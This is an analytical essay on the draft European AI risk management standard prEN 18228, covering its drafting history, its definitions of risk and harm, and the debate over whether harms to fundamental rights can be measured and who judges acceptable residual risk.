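# Fundamental rights in the European risk management standard for AI (prEN 18228)

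## Article 9 of the AI Act and the European risk management standard

prEN 18228, titled *AI Risk Management*, is a draft European standard for organisations that supply AI systems to the EU market. It supports Article 9 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system must manage the risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as non-discrimination, privacy and an effective remedy.

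A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I of the Act). Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical Annex III system.

The method comes from product safety. Makers of machines and medical devices have long listed hazards, estimated how likely and severe an injury would be, reduced the risk, and then decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The EU legislature kept this method and added fundamental rights to what it protects. In a webinar on the Act's risk management logic, the European Commission (2024) called the result "enhanced product regulation". Adding rights makes the standard contentious. A broken arm is plainly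 a harm, and one can count how often it happens, but whether an interference (a limitation of a fundamental right) is lawful depends on whether someone can justify it.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9(2) describes risk management as a continuous four-step process that runs throughout the system's life, with regular review.

The provider begins by identifying and analysing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it for its intended purpose. The provider defines that purpose in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so it has some influence over which risks it considers first. For the ranking software, an obvious risk is that it scores women lower for technical jobs because past recruiters did.

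Next the provider estimates and evaluates the risks, which must include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. One example would be a recruiter who, against the instructions, rejects everyone below a certain score without opening their applications.

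Providers must run a post-market monitoring system, and in the third step they must evaluate any further risks that its data reveal. Finally, they adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures, which Article 9(2)(d) ties to the risks found in the first step. On its own, that would leave out risks from misuse, but Article 9(5) closes most of the gap because it covers the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2.

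Article 9(5) also ranks the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also inform deployers, the organisations that use the system, and train them where appropriate. The measures must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no threshold for that judgement and does not specify who makes it.

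Under Article 9(6) to (8), providers must test their systems to find the best risk management measures and to confirm that the systems perform consistently and meet the Act's other requirements. Providers may test at any time during development but must do so before the system reaches the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. They may also test in real-world conditions. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but it sets no separate standard of protection for them.

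Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the design or development of the system, or by supplying adequate technical information. The maker of the ranking software can rebalance its training data, drop a variable that stands in for sex, and tell employers for which jobs it has never tested the ranking. It cannot give a rejected applicant a working appeal procedure, and it does not decide whether an employer should rank people by machine at all. Many interferences with rights come from such decisions by employers, police forces or benefits offices. The Act addresses some of them through separate duties on deployers, including a fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers must carry out before they use a system.

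How much Article 9(3) excludes depends on how broadly its closing reference to "technical information" is read. A broad reading excludes few risks, because warning the deployer about a known risk almost always reduces it a little. On a narrow reading, a provider could exclude a serious risk precisely because no design change would reduce it, and that risk would never be tested for acceptability. The narrow reading fits poorly with the article's purpose, but the wording allows it.

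Providers also use the results of risk management under Article 9 to meet the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, the risk management system helps a provider work out what "effective" human oversight means for its product, or which statistical properties of its data are "appropriate". A weak assessment of risks to rights would therefore weaken compliance with those requirements too.

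### How a standard acquires legal effect

Article 9 leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, as EU product laws usually do. These are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. These are two European standardisation organisations whose members are the national standards bodies.

The Commission first issues a standardisation request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. A technical committee then writes a draft, which goes to public enquiry, where anyone may comment through a national standards body and the national bodies vote. Normally a formal vote follows, although CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that the delayed AI standards may skip it if the enquiry vote is positive. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites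 it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission describes this presumption of conformity, in its guidance on AI standards, as a shift in the burden of proof, since a public authority then has to disprove conformity. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that satisfies Article 9 by other means has to demonstrate compliance itself. The presumption matters more because Article 43 lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity, without an outside body.

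The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard needs an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the provisions of the law. If prEN 18228 dealt with fundamental rights only superficially, the scope of the presumption would depend on what Annex Z lists and how strictly the Commission checks it.

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten areas, the first of which was risk management. In Annex II, the Commission asked for specifications for a risk management system that runs as a continuous, iterative process throughout the life of an AI system and aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording is close to that of the Act. It specifies what to protect and the general form of the process,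 but leaves the method to the committee.

The Commission replaced this request in June 2025. It explained in the new request's recitals that the requirements in Annex II should reflect the final text of the Act, so the committee must follow Article 9 as adopted, including the limit in paragraph 3. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission must also ask for standards that are clear and consistent with those already used for regulated products. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

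### The drafting of prEN 18228

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its remit is to write AI standards that meet the needs of Europe's market and society and, above all, support EU law and values, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. JTC 21's Working Group 2, "Operational aspects", is responsible for risk management and the related standard on quality management.

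The German standards body dates the start of the risk management project to 9 April 2024. By that September, JTC 21 had declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributed the decision to "the specificities of the European context". JTC 21 had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, as a European standard. But that guidance builds on ISO 31000, which treats risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives, whereas Article 9 protects people from the organisation's product. This difference probably explains the decision not to develop the standard jointly. Around the time of that decision, Working Group 2 set up three subgroups, one of them on risk acceptability.

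The draft went to an internal committee ballot in June 2025 and drew "a substantial number of comments", according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Many participants were dissatisfied with the editors' answers. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported more than 400 reconsideration requests, in which participants ask the group to look again at how it resolved a comment. To finish sooner, the working group set aside earlier contributions towards a catalogue of risks and planned to take them up as a separate project in 2026.

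Working Group 2 completed the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, while a revised scope was still awaiting approval, according to ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The Commission had told JTC 21 in November 2025 that it would assess every requested standard before its enquiry. The enquiry began on 7 May 2026. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists February 2025 as the due date, so the enquiry began about fifteen months late.

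National comment periods differed. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July, and its Swedish counterpart SIS (2026) from 11 May to 1 July. DIN, the German body, then listed a further enquiry from 11 September to 11 November. The entry for that period, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is for a German and English edition of prEN 18228:2026. It replaced an English-only edition that DIN had dated June 2026 and has since withdrawn. Both editions carry the same draft number and belong to the same project, so JTC 21 is unlikely to have revised the draft between them. DIN gives no reason for the second round, but the most plausible one is that the German translation had become available.

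No enquiry vote result or Commission assessment of the draft was publicly known by early December 2026. If the Commission carried out the check it had promised before the enquiry, it has not published the findings. The catalogue lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, which would miss the target of the last quarter of 2026 that CEN and CENELEC set when they sped up the work.

### The new dates for high-risk systems

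The EU has already changed when the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply because the standards were missing. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date depend on the availability of standards and other support. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and adopted them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

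Article 9 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Both dates hold whether or not prEN 18228 is ready. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objected in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers may rush non-compliant systems to market before the December 2027 date, since systems on sale by then stay exempt unless their providers modify them substantively.

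The companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, gives some idea of whether the risk management standard can arrive in time. Its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. The draft failed the vote on both the number of countries in favour and their share of population, and the committee had 1,288 comments to resolve. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised text on 12 July and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, just under nine months after the enquiry closed. If prEN 18228 took as long from the close of the German comment period, it would take effect in early August 2027, four months before providers of Annex III systems need it. That schedule is feasible, but it leaves little time for a dispute over rights at the Commission's final check.

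### What the public can read

Standards bodies sell the full 71-page draft, with DIN charging from €173.40. SFS let anyone who registered read it during the Finnish comment period. The sample (CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and a slightly longer extract in the iTeh catalogue are still free. Together they contain the list of contents, the introduction, the scope and the definitions as far as "acceptable risk". The headings alone show that the draft follows Article 9 closely.

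| Article 9 | Corresponding headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Identifying and analysing risks, 9(2)(a) | 6 Risk analysis; 6.2 Risk identification |
| Estimating and evaluating risks, including misuse, 9(2)(b) | 6.2.2 Reasonably foreseeable misuse; 6.3 Risk estimation; 7 Risk evaluation |
| Post-market data, 9(2)(c) | 12 Pre-market and post-market activities |
| Risk measures, 9(2)(d) and 9(5) | 9 Risk control; 9.1 Hierarchy of risk control |
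| Acceptable residual risk, 9(5) | 4.4 Risk acceptability criteria; 9.3 Residual risk evaluation; 10 Evaluation of overall residual risk |
| Testing, 9(6) to 9(8) | 8 Testing |
| Minors and vulnerable groups, 9(9) | No heading of its own; "vulnerable group" is a defined term |
| Limit to risks the provider can reduce, 9(3) | No heading of its own |

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The parts of the text that matter most for fundamental rights are clause 4.4, on the criteria by which a provider accepts a risk, and Annex C, "Fundamental rights considerations". Both are among the pages for sale. Annex C is informative, so it offers guidance and contains no requirements.

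## Whether harm to a right can be measured as a risk

prEN 18228 uses the same concept of risk for a burn, a collision and an act of discrimination. Its introduction, in the free extract at iTeh Standards, gives risk two components: the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. This follows Article 3(2) of the AI Act, which calls risk the "combination" of the two. The Act prescribes no formula, so a standard may let providers multiply two numbers or place each risk in a grid of likelihood against severity.

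### From hazard to harm

Before estimating either component, a provider has to work out how the harm could happen. The headings of clause 6.2.4 and Annex B.2 name a chain that runs from hazard through risk scenario and hazardous situation to harm. Medical device standards use almost the same chain. In these standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. A sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation, and the draft's "risk scenario" probably replaces that sequence.

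In an insulin pump, for instance, the hazard is too much insulin. A faulty sensor reports high blood sugar, the pump gives its wearer too large a dose, and the wearer faints. For the software that ranks job applicants, the hazard might be a preference for men that it learned from past recruiters. In the risk scenario, an employer uses the ranking to choose whom to interview. The hazardous situation arises when a qualified woman applies, and the employer then turns her down because the model scored her too low.

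To find such chains, the provider starts from the system's intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and characteristics. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes among those characteristics how autonomous and adaptive the system is in operation. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of each harm (clause 6.3) and evaluates the resulting risk (clause 7). Annex A gives five pages of example hazards, scenarios, situations and harms.

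Makers of medical devices often split the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. If a pump overdoses its wearer on one day in 10,000, and one overdose in ten causes fainting, the probability of fainting is one in 100,000 per day of use.

According to its introduction, the draft rests on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". It takes its definition of risk management from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which advises committees on safety in medical device standards, and adds a reference to the AI system's life cycle. Its definition of a risk management file comes from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. In that standard, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The draft had to add rights to this definition, and it counts damage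 to property or the environment only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Risk to people and risk to an organisation

The main alternative to the product safety model was ISO 31000, which deals with risks to an organisation's objectives. The two approaches can rank the same problem very differently. If rejected applicants rarely sue, discrimination costs the maker of ranking software little, and an assessment of risks to the company might place it below a server failure. An assessment of risks to people would count the applicant's loss, which is the same whether or not she sues. The draft covers risks to people, and its scope excludes "risk faced by organizations".

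*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggested using harmonised product-safety standards as a reference but warned that risks to fundamental rights would need new elements. The brief gives its authors' own opinions.

The European Commission applied the same distinction when it examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could support Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission reported "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable. The finding does not formally cover Article 9, but Article 17 requires a quality management system to include the Article 9 risk management system, so the same mismatch would arise there.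 The draft gives ISO 31000 only a one-page informative annex.

Product safety therefore directs the provider's attention to the right people. Its methods of measurement, however, developed around injuries.

### The objection from measurability

Several legal scholars doubt that those methods can work for rights. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, observed of the Commission's original proposal that it covered threats of human rights violations, which are difficult to quantify, where earlier EU risk laws had covered measurable physical threats. A post on the University of Oxford (2025) law faculty's blog described the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

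1. An authority or company either respects a right or violates it.
2. A violation need not cause measurable damage.
3. Severity has no common unit across different rights.
4. Probability combined with severity therefore misdescribes what is wrong with violating a right.

A court's final verdict is that a right either was or was not violated. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, accept this for violations but argue that interferences with rights come in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, filming them there is worse, and filming them through their living-room window is worse still. The EU's Court of Justice also treats some interferences as more serious than others. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that retaining people's traffic and location data to fight crime was such a serious interference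 that only fighting serious crime could justify it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

An interference with a right can be more or less severe, even when the verdict on whether it violates the right is a yes or no. But the Court grades severity to decide how strong the justification for the interference must be. A risk estimate combines that grade with a probability and leaves out the justification.

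Probability may also be of little use. Live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past the camera, so the interference is certain and only its lawfulness is in doubt. As Malgieri and Santos read them, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave treat a risk to a right as this kind of uncertainty about whether the system violates the right. A provider can then judge the risk by little except how closely its system resembles a clear violation.

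A British case on facial recognition also supports the claim that a violation need not cause measurable damage. South Wales Police ran more than 60 live trials from May 2017 and may have captured the faces of 500,000 people, according to MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues (2024), in *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks*. The Court of Appeal found a breach of the right to privacy, although most of those people presumably lost neither money nor liberty. The court also faulted the police for not gathering enough evidence that the software did not discriminate.

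The AI Act reflects this difference. Its definition of a serious incident, which the draft copies, requires "serious harm" in cases involving health, property or the environment. For fundamental rights, it requires only an infringement of obligations intended to protect them.

How much this matters for the draft depends on what "harm" means. If it means measurable damage, the method misses many violations. Malgieri and Santos warn that assessors would then concentrate on economic and medical losses, because those are the easiest to count. MacLaren and colleagues, who wrote their case collection for the standards' drafters, define harm as an interference with a right. Under that definition, every unlawful scan counts as harm. Article 6(3) of the Act supports the wider reading, since it refers to harm to "health, safety or fundamental rights".

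The wider reading, which counts the violation of a right as harm in itself, changes how risk is estimated, though. An overdose from an insulin pump doesn't always make the wearer faint, so the maker estimates how often it does. But when a model gives a woman a lower score because of her sex, she has already been wronged, and there is no later step whose probability the provider could estimate or reduce.

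As for a common unit, nobody has proposed a convincing one. Malgieri and Santos complain that existing methods define severity by synonyms such as "gravity" and "magnitude". They propose three groups of parameters instead:

- features of the legal breach, such as its duration, its reversibility and how seriously the law itself treats it;
- how severe the breach seems to the individuals and groups affected and to society at large;
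- its practical consequences for people's lives, including money and well-being.

An assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high and then judges the interference as a whole. The result is a ranking without a unit, so the assessor cannot use it to establish that one grave intrusion on privacy equals three moderate restrictions on education. Multiplying such a rank by a probability would give a falsely precise number.

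Medical device manufacturers face a similar problem, because there is no natural unit for comparing a burn with a missed cancer. They commonly sort harms into levels from negligible to catastrophic. Human rights law also has some ranking, since the European Court of Human Rights counts the right to life and the ban on torture among the most fundamental provisions of its Convention. The lack of a common unit is therefore a good reason to distrust exact scores for rights, but a weaker reason to reject ranking altogether.

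A harder problem is that measures of harm to a single right can disagree. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, discuss COMPAS, a US program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It penalised African-Americans by one measure of fairness and was fair by another, and many such measures are incompatible. The same problem arises in facial recognition. One type of measure compares the groups for which a system works best and worst, but small changes in the test can alter the result completely. Another averages over all groups and is more stable, but it can hide very poor performance for one of them. The choice of measure partly determines whether anyone appears to have suffered discrimination, and Gornet and Maxwell conclude that regulators and judges should make that choice.

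They also reject thresholds for unfairness. A product standard can specify how long a door must resist fire, but a threshold for unfairness would in effect permit some discrimination, and a company could stop improving its system once it was "fair enough". In their view, violations depend too much on context for compliance with a standard to show that there are none.

These arguments support only the narrower conclusion that a risk estimate cannot establish that a system respects a right. A provider can still use one to identify where violations are likely and which would be gravest. In *The EU AI act*, Almada and Petit (2023) named "a mismatch between means and ends" among the problems of joining product safety to rights protection. In their later article, *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two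 traditions. This leaves open the possibility that a careful version of the method could work if it accounted for those differences.

### An invented example: 10,000 job applicants

Suppose an employer uses ranking software on 10,000 applicants, half of them men and half women. The software wrongly rejects 2% of the men and 6% of the women, turning them down although they meet the job's requirements. The table shows this starting point and three variations. All figures are invented.

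| Invented case | Men wrongly rejected | Women wrongly rejected | Total | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 100 (2%) | 300 (6%) | 400 (4%) | 3 |
| 9,000 men, 1,000 women | 180 (2%) | 60 (6%) | 240 (2.4%) | 3 |
| Equal groups, both error rates halved | 50 (1%) | 150 (3%) | 200 (2%) | 3 |
| Equal groups, men's rate raised to 6% | 300 (6%) | 300 (6%) | 600 (6%) | 1 |

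A simple risk estimate for the starting point would give a 4% probability of wrongful rejection and perhaps a medium severity, since the applicant loses one chance at a job. The provider can use this estimate to identify a frequent error that affects 400 people and to set a baseline for testing improvements.

The overall figure can also be misleading. When women make up only a tenth of the applicants, it falls to 2.4%, although each woman faces the same 6% risk as before. The system looks safer the smaller the disadvantaged group is. A competent provider would avoid this problem by calculating the risk separately for each group.

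Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability, and EU equality directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a ground. A single woman rejected because of her sex can complain of it, and a low error rate among other applicants is no defence. MacLaren and colleagues describe a real case in which software used by the tutoring company iTutorGroup automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. It rejected more than 200 people in all, but the rule would have been discriminatory however rarely it applied.

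Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify using it. Suppose the software marks down gaps in employment, which more women have because of childcare. The difference between 6% and 2% is evidence of a disadvantage. The employer would then have to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Whether the criterion meets this test depends on the job and on the alternatives, so it cannot be determined from the probability and severity of harm.

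The two kinds of assessment can conflict. Halving both error rates halves the total risk but leaves women three times as likely as men to be wrongly rejected. Raising the men's rate to 6% removes the disparity by wrongly rejecting 200 more men, which no sensible provider would consider an improvement. The gap also looks small if the starting figures are given as the share of people who avoid wrongful rejection, which is 98% of men and 94% of women.

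All of these numbers depend on knowing which applicants were qualified. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of CVs, and it reportedly marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". If a provider tested such a tool against hiring decisions from the same years, bias in those decisions would cause some wrongful rejections of women to be counted as correct, and the measured risk would be too low.

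### Replies to the objection

JTC 21 can answer that the legislature made this choice. The Act defines risk through the probability and severity of harm, and Article 9 extends risk management to fundamental rights. A standard built on another concept would not fit the law it supports. This is a good defence of the committee, but the objection still applies to the legislature's choice. The Act is also inconsistent on this point. Article 27, which requires some deployers to carry out impact assessments, refers to an "impact on fundamental rights", a broader notion than harm.

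A better reply is that violations need to be prevented. Courts usually judge a violation after it has happened, whereas a provider must decide what to fix before any court has seen the system. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) sees potentially profound effects where AI systems help decide who receives public benefits or asylum, and a later judgment may come too late for a person who was refused. MacLaren and colleagues point to the cost and burden of litigation as a reason to prevent violations, while accepting that no process can eliminate every risk. Time and money are limited, so prevention requires some ranking of dangers. A rough ranking is enough, provided that nobody treats a low rank as proof that an interference is lawful.

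Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, went further and argued that standards can and should take account of rights. Ho-Dac is a law professor and a volunteer expert on the French standards commission for AI. Respect for rights depends heavily on the individual case, while companies need predictable rules. Standards can help by giving providers methods to analyse and anticipate a system's effects on people's rights. In Ho-Dac's view, standards should not balance rights against other interests or set an acceptable level of infringement.

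This position overlaps with that of Gornet and Maxwell, who also want standards to describe how to run a risk management system, define the available fairness measures and provide a common vocabulary. The two positions differ on harmonised standards. Gornet and Maxwell expect harmonised standards always to aim at thresholds, because the legal function of these standards is to signal compliance.

### How far the 2026 draft answers its critics

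All of these criticisms predate the text that went to public enquiry in May 2026. Ho-Dac, Grozdanovski and De Cooman, and Almada and Petit (in their first paper) wrote about the Act before it was adopted. Gornet and Maxwell wrote before it was officially published, and the article by Malgieri and Santos appeared in February 2025. The risk management standard was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, as Nannini and colleagues noted.

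The draft partly answers the criticism about thresholds. Its scope states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it sets no permitted rate of discrimination. Instead, it requires providers to set their own criteria.

The draft's approach to measurability matches that of the replies. It keeps probability and severity for all three kinds of risk, and it puts its fundamental rights considerations in an annex that contains no requirements. One heading in that annex refers to "fundamental rights interferences", which suggests that the drafters had more than measurable damage in mind. The definition of harm in clause 3.6.3 matters more because the requirements rely on it, but it is in the part of the draft that is only available for purchase. If the definition includes interferences, a provider must count every discriminatory rejection as a harm. If it stays close to the medical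 device standard, a provider could argue that a woman wrongly rejected by the software suffered no harm because she soon found an equally good job elsewhere.

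## Who decides when a risk to a right is acceptable

The definition of harm in clause 3.6.3 is publicly available in the longer free extract at iTeh Standards. It includes interference with a fundamental right as well as injury to health. According to a note on the term "interference", the person need not suffer any detriment. The woman the ranking software rejects because of her sex has therefore suffered harm, even if she quickly finds another job.

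This definition includes lawful interferences with rights. For example, a benefits office that checks a claimant's bank records interferes with her privacy, and the check counts as harm even if the law allows it. The provider therefore has to separate justified interferences from unjustified ones later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What the provider has to decide

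Article 9 leaves open who decides when a risk to a right is acceptable. The draft gives that decision to the provider, who must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. Because the draft sets no levels of acceptable risk, the provider must also set "objective criteria for risk acceptability".

The clauses on these criteria must be bought, but their headings and the public definitions show the order of the steps. Clause 4.2.2, under management responsibilities, concerns a policy for establishing the criteria. EN ISO 14971, the medical device standard, similarly has top management set the policy, from which the criteria for each product follow. This makes it harder for a product team to choose criteria that fit its test results. Clause 4.4 then covers, in about four pages, general requirements, a process for setting and updating the criteria for individual residual risks,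 and a separate process for the overall residual risk. Annex D has one page on the objective evidence behind the criteria.

Evidence that a system meets a criterion does not show that the criterion is the right one. The draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", which no provider can discover by testing its product. Consultation might help. A note in the definitions describes it as useful for considering different views when a provider sets its criteria, and the draft lists bodies that can represent affected groups, such as NGOs and ombudspersons. The note does not require consultation, although clause 4.4.2 may.

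Once it has criteria, the provider reduces the risks in the order that Article 9(5) prescribes. For a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, the provider would start with the design, for instance by removing nationality from the data. It would then add controls, such as a caseworker's check before any payment stops, and finally tell the benefits office how often the flags are wrong. Without this hierarchy of risk control (clause 9.1), a provider could try to meet its criteria with only a warning in the manual. The provider then evaluates what remains of each risk (clause 9.3).

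People have long disputed how far a provider must reduce risks before it may stop. The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce them "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this test unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. Taken literally, it would almost never let a provider stop, because more data or testing could nearly always remove a little more risk. The adopted Act refers instead to what is technically feasible, but someone still has to judge when the remaining risk is low enough.

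Clause 10 requires a separate evaluation of the overall residual risk, since risks that are acceptable one by one may not be acceptable together. For example, the fraud system might examine a claimant's bank data, flag her wrongly and give her no reason she can understand. Makers of medical devices weigh the overall risk against the device's benefits, and the patient usually bears the risk and gets the benefits. With fraud detection, the benefits office and taxpayers gain while claimants bear the risk, so a large benefit does much less to justify the risk.

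### Fundamental rights in Annex C

Annex C, which covers fundamental rights, is about five pages long. It is informative, so a provider can meet the standard's requirements without following it. The fullest public outline is the table of contents that DIN published with its English edition.

Part C.2 covers variation in the protection of rights. It asks who has a legal obligation to respect a right, and then deals with the right's scope, strength and character. Three public definitions suggest what this involves:

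- an absolute right, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, even in a state of emergency;
- a qualified right, with which the law permits interference under certain conditions;
- a privately enforceable right, which private persons and companies have an enhanced legal responsibility to protect.

These distinctions affect whether a risk is acceptable. If a system would interfere with an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, that risk should not be accepted, however low its probability. For a qualified right such as privacy, the provider needs to know whether the legal conditions for interference are met. The third category is easier to misuse, because a private software company might conclude that a right binds only the state and leave it out of its assessment, even though its customer is a public authority. The definition of harm does not support that reading, since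 it covers interference regardless of who bears the legal duty.

Part C.3 concerns acceptability criteria for interferences with rights. Apart from a general introduction, its only heading is "Assessing the extent of an interference with fundamental rights". Besides the seriousness of an interference, a court would consider its justification and whether less intrusive alternatives exist. The three pages of C.3 may discuss these points, but no heading mentions them.

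### What the draft no longer covers

The project began with a broader scope, which DIN's project entry still shows. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) described much the same scope in February, although the working group had finished its text two months earlier.

| Subject | Earlier scope | 2026 scope |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations and individuals who provide, use or are affected by AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
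| Vulnerable people | Explicit considerations | Not mentioned |
| Effects covered | On individuals, organisations, the market and society | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Judging whether measures suffice | Methods for determining whether they lead to an acceptable level of risk | Providers set objective criteria; no acceptable levels |

Some of these changes matter little. Article 9 applies to providers, so a standard that supports it can reasonably do the same. The scope no longer mentions vulnerable people, but the text still defines "vulnerable group" and adds seven notes to the definition. One of them covers people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, as many benefit claimants do. Effects on society are only partly covered. A note allows that an interference can be "societal", but harm now means harm to persons or groups of persons.

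The last row shows a bigger loss, because a method for judging whether a set of measures is sufficient would have given providers and authorities something in common to check. Under the 2026 scope, the standard would instead provide a process for setting criteria, and two providers could follow it and reach different answers.

The draft also lacks two pieces of work that could have helped, the catalogue of risks that Working Group 2 postponed to save time and fundamental rights impact assessment, which JTC 21 is treating separately. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of AI in credit and insurance must carry out such an assessment. The Commission's AI Office was preparing a template for them with help from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), according to the agency's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025).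 These deployers know far more than the provider about how they will use the system, but their assessment comes after the provider has accepted the residual risk and put the product on sale.

### The objection to letting providers decide

Many people would object to a company deciding how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) develops this objection most fully, arguing that setting an acceptable level is a normative and political decision. Regulators of workplace chemicals can draw on studies of the dose at which a substance causes illness. Research can explain why an AI system discriminates, but no study can establish how much discrimination people should tolerate.

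Courts and legislatures normally use the proportionality test to decide whether a limitation of a right is acceptable. The test asks whether the limitation has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for achieving it, and is not excessive. Article 52 of the Charter also requires the limitation to have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. In court, a conflicting right or the public interest can justify the limitation, but Orwat and colleagues object that a provider weighs the violation against its own profits.

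They expect that a provider that chooses its own limit on acceptable risk will tend to reduce risk only that far, and is unlikely to ask whether its customer should use an AI system at all. The provider also decides how large a sample to test and how hard to look for errors, so it influences the measured risk as well as the limit. They also oppose leaving the decision to a standards body, which they consider no better placed to make it. They want it made through democratic processes that include the people affected.

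The provider has a conflict of interest, but its judgement is not final. Market surveillance authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and FRA stresses that only courts can ultimately decide whether a violation has occurred. However, the presumption of conformity weakens this safeguard, because the standard sets no acceptable level of risk that an authority could compare with the provider's own to rebut the presumption.

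### The case for a process standard

Orwat and colleagues also provide much of the case against having the standard set the acceptable levels itself. In medicine, the worse error is usually missing a disease, while in criminal law it is convicting an innocent person. Even within medicine, a hospital manager planning services may need a different concept of fairness from a doctor treating one patient. A single limit on error rates for all high-risk systems would therefore be wrong for most of them.

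A limit might also legitimize violations that fall below it, as Gornet and Maxwell warned about thresholds for unfairness. Orwat and colleagues argue that accepting that a certain percentage of people will face a risk to their rights denies those people equal moral worth.

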